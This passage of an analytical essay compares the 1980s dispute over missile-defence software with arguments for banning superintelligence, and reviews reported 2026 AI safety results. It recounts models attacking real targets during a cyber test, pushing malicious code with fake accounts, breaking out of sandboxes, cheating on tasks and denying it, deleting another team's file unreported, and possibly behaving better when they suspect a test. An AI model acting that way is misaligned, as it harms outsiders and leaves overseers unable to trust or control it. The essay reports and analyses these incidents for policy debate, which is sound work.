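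They may be too optimistic. Opinions can also converge because several years pass without a disaster, or because most of the people who understand the systems work for the companies that sell them. And if most AI researchers worry more about other things than about extinction, a majority could declare superintelligence safe without thinking hard about the main danger. A better condition would specify what evidence is required as well as who judges it. For example, it could require teams with no stake in the result to spend a year trying to make the system escape, and to publish what they find.

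A permanent ban has the same problem, because somebody still has to decide whether a new model matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, and the developer will argue that it falls just short. A regulator who wrongly agrees lets the company build what the law prohibits, with the same result as wrongly declaring a superintelligence safe. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, an agency that does not exist yet would make that decision, and whoever is president at the time would choose its head.

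## The dispute over missile defence in the 1980s

Congress has passed a conditional ban on an unproven technology before. In 1985 it barred deployment of a shield against nuclear missiles until it met two criteria. Some scientists were arguing that nobody could ever trust such a shield, and others soon argued that nobody knew enough to judge it.

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, aimed to create a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon set up an office, SDIO, to research lasers, particle beams and small rockets that could destroy missiles as they rose and warheads as they coasted through space or fell. Computers would have to detect the attack, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets within about half an hour.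 Two former SDIO directors put the cost by 1993 at $30 billion, in an article reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023).

### Parnas and the software

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had helped develop software for Navy aircraft, resigned from an SDIO advisory panel on 28 June 1985. He remained a consultant to the Navy and told The New York Times (1985) that his objections were not ideological. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) gives his reasons in eight short essays.

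He first contrasted software with most other engineering. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and twenty, an engineer can infer that it will hold fifteen, because small changes in load have small effects. A program has a vast number of separate states, and a tiny change in its input can have a huge effect, so an engineer can infer little about the next case from one passed test. Programmers rely on trial and error, releasing a program, waiting for it to fail and then fixing it.

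Parnas argued that this would not work for SDI. Programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys that the Soviets could change on the day of an attack, and they couldn't predict which American satellites and computers would survive. Nobody could test the whole system realistically without a nuclear war. The Navy had sometimes flown programmers to its ships by helicopter to fix bugs, but a nuclear war would be over before anyone could fix one.

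He did not expect mathematical proof to help either. The proofs he had seen covered programs well under 500 lines long. A proof also only shows that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for an unknown attack.

He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". This is a claim about verification, since a shield that nobody can trust might still work. But his introduction also says that many computer scientists believe such systems "cannot be built", and this stronger claim spread. *Science* reported that he thought inherent limits on software made SDI's goal unattainable (quoted in McCarthy, 1985, *Statement on SDI*). An article for teachers of computing (Bowyer, 2002) says he argued that trustworthy SDI software was impossible "in principle".

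John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in a draft called *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. In a letter a few days later, McCarthy (1985) accused scientists who called reliable SDI software impossible of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. He was right that there is no such law, but Parnas hadn't relied on one. Parnas had objected that nobody could say what the program had to do or test it before it was used. Still, the scientists' categorical claim clearly damaged their credibility with a distinguished colleague.

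Some people told Parnas that they knew the software was unachievable but wanted SDI to continue because it might fund good research. He thought this pretence was unjustified, but he wanted teams of scientists and engineers to run the good parts of the research outside SDIO.

### A different architecture

The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, published its findings that December in *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It concluded that the software was feasible with technologies that could be developed "within the next several years". But it agreed with Parnas about much else, calling battle management the "paramount strategic defense problem" and criticising contractors for choosing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software as an accessory.

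The panel proposed changing the design. It found that benefits of tight coordination across the whole system, such as preventing two weapons from shooting at the same target, improved performance by only about 20 percent. Without that coordination, small groups of satellites could fight largely on their own, and engineers could test a few parts and infer how the whole would perform. The panel pointed out that nobody had tested a full-scale American nuclear attack either. If a type of missile had hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners could expect about 80 percent of those missiles to hit, because one missile's failure doesn't generally cause another's.

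That inference requires failures to be independent. Suppose 1,000 warheads face three layers of defence, each of which stops 80 percent of what reaches it. If the layers fail independently, $1{,}000 \times 0.2^3 = 8$ warheads get through. Now add a 5 percent chance that a shared software error disables all three layers. The expected number rises to $0.95 \times 8 + 0.05 \times 1{,}000$, or about 58, mostly because of the shared error, which tests of separate parts might miss. Looser coordination makes some shared errors less likely, but satellites that run the same program have the same bugs, and the Soviets could fool all of them with one new decoy. The Eastport group answered Parnas well on testing but less well on unknown conditions.

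The Eastport group also assumed a more modest goal. Parnas had asked whether anyone could trust a shield meant to make nuclear weapons obsolete. The group did not expect early deployments to be nearly perfect, and thought they would mainly make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, which a shield with a few bugs could do.

Supporters of SDI had little reason to dwell on this difference. SDIO's covering memo quoted the panel's favourable conclusion as the essence of its report, though it conceded that battle management might be what held the programme back. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* said that critics wrongly assumed a single unified software package. Supporters could answer "never" with an alternative design that existed only on paper. Parnas and another critic, Herbert Lin, objected to the panel's conclusions. Cohen and Seitz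 responded in *Star Wars Software* by accusing each of pursuing "his own crusade" and saying that proposing national policy had not been the panel's job.

### "A decade or more"

In April 1987 the American Physical Society, the main society of American physicists, published a study of laser and particle-beam weapons, *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*. The study group included scientists from weapons laboratories and the US Military Academy, so officials could not easily dismiss it as a group of activists. It said there was too little information to decide whether these weapons could ever reach the necessary performance. It estimated that, even in the best case, learning enough for an informed decision would take "a decade or more of intensive research".

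They supported this with specific gaps:

| Laser | Demonstrated by 1987 | Improvement needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride | More than 200 kilowatts | 100 times |
| Atomic iodine | 5 kilowatts | 100,000 times |
| Excimer (ultraviolet) | About 10 kilojoules a pulse | 10,000 times |

Supporters of SDI attacked this claim too. In May, Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory published a far more optimistic 70-page paper, and a critique he wrote with a colleague appeared in the Congressional Record. In November, Canavan and the study's two chairmen argued over ten technical points in *Debate on APS Directed‐Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987), with the chairmen answering each one. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* said the physicists had not substantiated their estimate of a decade or more. But even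 a shorter estimate would have meant that the weapons were not ready. SDI's supporters could not use a paper design to answer the physicists as easily as they had answered Parnas, because the physicists had never said that no design would work.

Press coverage also kept more of the physicists' caution. In New Zealand, The Press' *‘Star wars’ obstacles thought daunting* (1987) reported that it would take at least a decade to find out whether the plan could work. The newspaper applied the finding to the whole shield, although the physicists had not reviewed rocket interceptors in detail, or software and costs.

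That omission gave supporters a way around the study. In March 1987, *The Case for Deploying SDI in the 1990s* had already proposed deploying the most mature technologies first and adding the rest later. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to start with small space-based rockets. The finding that lasers were at least ten years away did not directly count against rockets, just as Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about present techniques does not directly count against a company that claims to have new ones.

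Another weakness of the unreadiness claim was that the government agreed with it. In *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative*, a May 1985 White House directive, Reagan described SDI as research to determine "whether, and if so, how" defences could help. An official could therefore accept everything the physicists said and still ask Congress for ten more years of funding. Their findings were a strong argument against deploying beam weapons soon, but a poor one for ending the research.

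### Nitze's tests become law

Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, set out conditions for deployment in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), a defence had to be feasible, survivable and cost-effective at the margin. The last condition meant that adding a little more defence had to cost less than defeating it. If the Soviets could add a warhead for $10 million and the United States needed $30 million to stop it, the Soviets could overwhelm the defence for a third of the price. If defence were cheaper, they would have less reason to build more missiles.

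Nitze wanted both defences and an arms control agreement. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, says that some officials suspected him of planning to trade SDI away for an agreement. His tests were useful to him partly because nobody had to settle in advance whether SDI would work.

Congress wrote two of the three tests into *Public Law 99-145* (1985) that November. Before a system could be deployed, the president had to certify in writing that it could keep working under determined attack, and that keeping it effective would cost less than the Soviets would have to spend to overcome it. Congress then had to pass a further law to fund deployment. Feasibility was not a separate test, though a system that didn't work could hardly pass the other two. The same law made $2.75 billion available for SDI in the 1986 fiscal year. Both pessimists and optimists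 could support these conditions, as they could a conditional ban on superintelligence.

The condition was still in force when GAO's *Strategic Defense System* (1990) reported that the first phase would cost between $69.6 billion and $87 billion. The report also found that SDIO would not have tested that phase as a complete system by 1993. Congress repealed the condition in February 1996, according to notes in the United States Code's *Weapons development and procurement schedules* (2010). No president had deployed the shield by then.

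### What stopped the shield

Neither claim ended spending on missile defence. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Strategic Defenses*, President George H. W. Bush's administration asked for $4.6 billion for 1990, five years after Parnas resigned and three years after the physicists' study.

Parnas probably did make Congress pay more attention to software. In December 1985 it asked its technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, to study SDI, including whether anyone could meet the software requirements. Their 1988 report found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. The finding restated Parnas's worry as a probability, and Eastport's design, which existed only on paper, was not enough to refute it.

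Reagan's advisers treated software as a hard problem rather than an impossible one. According to the summary in the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987), Weinberger said in February of that year that there was nothing to deploy yet, but he hoped for a first deployment in 1993 or 1994. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that they didn't know enough to decide on that date and that battle management might be the biggest challenge.

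They spent much longer on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited American and Soviet missile defences. Weinberger complained that the usual reading of the treaty prevented realistic tests. Others warned Reagan that Congress might cut SDI's funding if he adopted a looser reading without consulting it. The treaty was therefore restricting the programme before the physicists published their study, and would have done so even if every scientist had believed the shield would work.

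Costs and the end of the Cold War mattered too. The Congressional Budget Office gave tight defence budgets as a reason Congress might cut SDI research. The Soviet Union, whose missiles the shield was meant to stop, dissolved in December 1991. The following July, a Senate committee voted to cut SDI's funding and delay ground-based interceptors, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Senate Armed Services Committee's About Face on the Missile Defense Act*. In 1993 President Clinton's administration replaced SDIO with an office that concentrated on defence against shorter-range missiles. With so many causes, nobody can say how much sooner the programme shrank because of the scientists. They seem to have influenced the questions Congress asked more than the amount it spent.

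Parnas's "never" did not keep later presidents from trying missile defence again. In December 2002, when the main concern was countries such as North Korea, President George W. Bush ordered a limited system for 2004 and 2005. In 2025 President Trump ordered a new national shield that would include interceptors in space. Bush's system did not refute Parnas, because it was not meant to stop a full Soviet attack.

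### Where the comparison with AI fails

Parnas, like Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that engineers need realistic tests and repeated attempts, and that they will get neither on the project in question. The Eastport group's reply resembles the proposal to build only programs that somebody knows how to check. The two disputes differ in what happens if the pessimists are right.

A shield that didn't work would mainly have wasted money. It could also have added to the danger, because a president who trusted it might have taken risks in a crisis, and the Soviets said they would build more missiles in response. But the danger came mostly from Soviet weapons that existed anyway, whereas with a superintelligence it would come from the system itself.

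Parnas argued that SDI would not work, while campaigners against superintelligence argue that it will work and that nobody will be able to govern it. Parnas's claim gave a buyer a reason to stop paying, but the campaigners' claim does not, because a system that nobody can fully control may still write software and make money for years before anything goes badly wrong. Technical progress could also strengthen the case for a halt, if AI became much more capable and control did not improve as well, whereas a laser 10,000 times as powerful would have weakened the case against SDI.

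Congress also had more power over SDI than it has over AI companies. It was SDI's only source of funding and could stop deployment by withholding money. Private investors pay for most AI development, so a similar condition on AI would have to forbid the work rather than decline to fund it, and it would not bind other countries.

Nitze's tests applied only to deployment, which made sense for a laser on a test range. An AI system can do harm while its developers are still testing it, as OpenAI's agent did when it broke into Hugging Face. A condition like the one Congress passed in 1985 would come too late for a superintelligence unless it applied before training. It would also need a new test. Nitze's compared two costs that analysts could try to estimate, but nobody has an equivalent measure of whether people can control a superintelligence.

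## Safety results and company assurances in 2026

In 2026, companies and outside testers measured how often current AI agents cheat, escape or act against people, though nobody can yet measure control over a superintelligence. The test results were alarming in July and looked much better by December.

### Cheating and escapes

In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted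 malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. AISI had also tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it.

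In November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. It had tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

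In December the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models on ordinary tasks. The lowest rate in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is 0.8 percent of runs, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The highest is 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. Such lapses may point to worse ones, since InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

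The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. A campaigner could fairly say that progress at the best companies offers little protection if a less careful company builds a superintelligence first.

The encouraging results also depend on testers noticing bad behaviour. Companies typically use one AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it plans. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that "alignment is not solved" and warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. If agents misbehave less often but monitors miss more of what they do, the measured rate of misbehaviour will fall faster than the true rate.

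### What good results can refute

None of these results refutes a claim about superintelligence, because no superintelligent system was tested. A much more capable system would have options that current models lack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its argument, noting that a model's capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

Even for current models, giving in to 3.1 percent of temptations does not amount to control. If an agent met 100 such temptations and gave in to each independently with that probability, the chance of at least one breach would be $1-0.969^{100}$, or about 96 percent. Ordinary work presumably involves fewer temptations than a test designed to create them, but companies run a great many agents.

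The models may also behave better because they can tell when someone is testing them. If Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test and otherwise broke out as often as Mythos 5 did, it would have to suspect about 92 percent of the tests to bring the rate down from 39 to 3.1 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in Anthropic's audits, suspicion of a test seemed to shape the model's choices in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. At that rate, awareness would explain a little under half of the improvement. But in AISI's tests, a pre-release version nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, so awareness could explain all of it. Considering the possibility does not mean acting on it, and cheema complains that Anthropic did not report how awareness changed the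 model's behaviour.

Models newer than Mythos 5 were behaving better, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed in October about whether this was because of better training or because the models could tell they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Campaigners still can't dismiss the improvement. If the July attack is evidence that today's methods will fail on a superintelligence, better behaviour in November must be at least weak evidence that they will work. Suppose someone gives the methods a 50 percent chance of working on a superintelligence. She expects good results on current models with 95 percent probability if the methods will work, and with 80 percent probability if they won't, since current models are easier to align. Good results should then raise her estimate to 54 percent, while bad results should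 lower it to 20 percent. She is right to give bad results more weight, but she can't ignore good ones.

Someone who is certain that alignment is impossible assigns it a probability of zero, which no test result can raise. No result on current models can therefore count against the impossibility claim. This certainty also makes the speaker look closed to evidence, a criticism Barnett and colleagues made of Yudkowsky and Soares.

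Most people won't do these calculations. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported Gray Swan's results. Its headline quotes a warning, but its search-engine description reads "The end of reward hacking?" (reward hacking is cheating to get a high score). Nobody has measured whether such coverage reduces support for a halt. But if a campaigner tells a senator that AI can never be controlled, and the senator then reads that breaches fell by more than 90% in a few months, she could easily conclude that the campaigner was wrong. If the campaigner had said only that nobody can control a superintelligence yet, the senator could welcome the improvement and ask how the company knows it will last.

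Different developments threaten the two claims:

| Development | Impossibility claim | Unreadiness claim |
|---|---|---|
| Current agents stop cheating in tests | Untouched, but may look wrong | Slightly weaker |
| A company announces that it can align a superintelligence | Untouched, for those who believe it | May seem answered, even if the company is mistaken |
| Most independent experts accept a method | Looks wrong, though the experts may be mistaken | Very hard to defend |
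| A superintelligence runs safely for ten years | Very hard to defend, though a later failure is possible | False |

### Readiness on a company's word

The best reason to prefer the impossibility claim is that saying alignment is not yet solved invites companies to announce that they have solved it. If legislators supported a halt only until alignment was solved, a confident announcement and a long technical document might be enough to end their support. Legislators who believed that no design could work would ignore both.

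OpenAI is already developing safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes them as comprehensive, structured and based on evidence, like those in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI thinks companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It does not claim to have matched the rigor of safety cases for aviation or nuclear power, and acknowledges that doing so will be hard.

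OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Frontier training has no live internet access, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI has backed its assurances with action, sometimes against its short-term interest. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them gained limited internet access.

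But OpenAI decides when its own models are ready. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability and worked out what safeguards the release would need. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that OpenAI had also set its own pace after the Hugging Face breach. Both decisions may have been right, but a company that wanted to release a dangerous model would have the same authority to make such decisions.

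On 1 September, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the year's incidents, and released the model. This was candid, but it means Anthropic came to regard its earlier rating as too confident. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data "and then we vibe", before deciding for itself whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of the decisions are good and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low. For biology, he wants to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. If a company doesn't specify in advance what result would count as a failure, it is unlikely to fail its own test.

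Companies can also borrow the campaigners' language. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that keeping people in control is both "the reason to keep building AI" and a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A voter who has heard only that humans must stay in control might think OpenAI and its critics want the same thing.

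Independent review addresses part of this worry. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The reviewers work on site in a secure environment, under rules about disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. They make it harder for a company to hide or overlook a bad result. But publishing a criticism does not stop a training run, and the company can later decide not to invite them back. A public regulator could refuse permission. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI itself asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before deployment and to support independent assessment.

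Even a regulator with a veto would need good evidence that a system is safe. If a system passes 1,000 independent and realistic trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about 0.3 percent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. For a superintelligence, a realistic trial may itself be what people fear, and the trial is no longer realistic if the system recognises it. An independent regulator would not have the company's bias, but it would lack the same evidence.

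Like the claim that alignment is impossible, a conditional ban can protect against a premature announcement of success. A company cannot end the ban by declaring success if the ban specifies the required evidence and people with no stake in the result judge that evidence. Such a ban can also appeal to the many people who don't believe alignment is impossible, who are the most likely to accept a company's announcement.

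### Decisive evidence that comes too late

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the idea of training AI systems by having them debate each other, takes a position between the two claims. In his October 2026 TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, he argues that the decisive evidence may come too late.

This holds even if alignment is possible and likely to work. Suppose two alignment methods make current models behave equally well, but only one keeps working as the models become superintelligent. Researchers can't tell which one by experimenting on current models. They could find out by building a superintelligence, but by then people might be unable to stop it. Yudkowsky similarly says that humanity gets only one try, but he also predicts that the try will fail. Someone who thinks it has a 90 percent chance of succeeding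 can still accept that nobody will know beforehand whether it will.

Good results on current models do little to refute this position, because it leads us to expect them. A company's announcement also does little to refute it, since the company lacks the same evidence as everyone else. This may be the easiest of the positions discussed here to defend before a committee, because listeners need only accept that a test on a weaker system may not establish how a stronger one behaves.

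The argument's weakness is that it gives legislators no way to decide when a ban should end. The ban may never end if they require decisive evidence, and if they accept less, they have to choose how much risk to take without a standard for how much is reasonable. Opponents of a halt may also use the same argument to say there is no point in waiting for an answer that arrives only after someone builds the system.

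That reply depends on evidence being either decisive or useless. In the earlier example, good results raised an estimate from 50 to only 54 percent because an unsound method would usually pass too. If an unsound method passed the test only 10 percent of the time and a sound one still passed 95 percent of the time, a good result would raise the estimate to about 90 percent. More time is useful if researchers use it to devise such tests. Some would involve deliberately training models to deceive and checking whether the test catches them, which the Sanders–Casar bill might forbid.

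### The argument from long failure

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that computer scientists had used for about a quarter of a century to argue that other problems are hard. This is a reason not to rely on the argument, sometimes made, that alignment is impossible because researchers have worked on it for more than twenty years without solving it.

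The hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which a solver gets a list of conditions on $n$ yes-or-no variables and must work out whether they can all hold together. Each condition names up to three variables and requires at least one of them to take a stated value. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ attempts. Researchers had found faster methods, but the number of steps still grew exponentially. The hypothesis said, roughly, that for some constant $c$ greater than 1, every algorithm needs at least $c^n$ steps on the hardest puzzles. The new algorithm takes fewer than $c^n$ steps for every such $c$, once $n$ is large enough. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), notes that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

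Three kinds of support for the impossibility claim are easy to run together, and they don't carry the same risk:

- **Theorems.** Turing's result about halting and Rice's theorem both have proofs. No future AI will overturn either one, although people can still misapply them.
- **Conjectures.** Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, meaning roughly that some puzzles are much harder to solve than to check. Nobody has proved it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger conjecture of the same sort.
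- **Records of failure.** Nobody has found a way to align a superintelligence. This is true, but it describes what people have tried so far.

The alignment limits discussed here don't seem to have relied on the refuted hypothesis. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on the halting problem, Panigrahy and Sharan on self-referential programs, and Nayebi on how much the agents have to tell each other. Yao's claim that checking a policy is coNP-complete comes closest to relying on it. The claim means that checking is as hard as any problem in a large class, but concluding that it is intractable requires the conjecture that P does not equal NP, which is still open. Yao's classification doesn't depend on the refuted hypothesis, which would have supported a stronger claim about how fast the difficulty grows.

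The refutation doesn't make alignment any easier, but it weakens the argument that alignment must be impossible because nobody has achieved it. Many able people had looked for a much faster 3-SAT algorithm and had taken their lack of success as a reason to think that none existed. Fewer people have worked on alignment, and for most of that time they had no advanced AI to study, so their failure is weaker evidence. The results that had assumed the hypothesis lost their support in October, though some of them may be true for other reasons. A permanent ban that rested only on the impossibility claim could lose its support just as suddenly, even if it was still a good policy.

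The same result is a problem for campaigners who say that alignment is decades away. If AI can settle old questions in mathematics, it might also quickly find a way to align its successors, as company researchers already hope.

But the 3-SAT proof is a poor analogy for handing alignment to an AI. Nobody had to trust the AI that found the proof, because a simple program could check every step against an exact statement of what it had to show. No such statement exists for "this superintelligence will not harm people". People have to judge whether a proposed method works, and if they can't, they have to trust the AI that proposed it or another AI. The 2026 tests give little reason for that trust, since most of the models that cheated would not admit it, and Mythos 5 gave bad reasons for attacking people. Companies already use AI in their safety assessments, and Anthropic's report includes Claude's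 review of the company's risk argument.

People can check some of this work without trusting the AI that does it. If a model finds a flaw in a safety method, researchers can confirm it by rerunning the experiment. But rerunning experiments can't confirm that no flaws remain. So for now, AI can give much better evidence that a company isn't ready than that it is.
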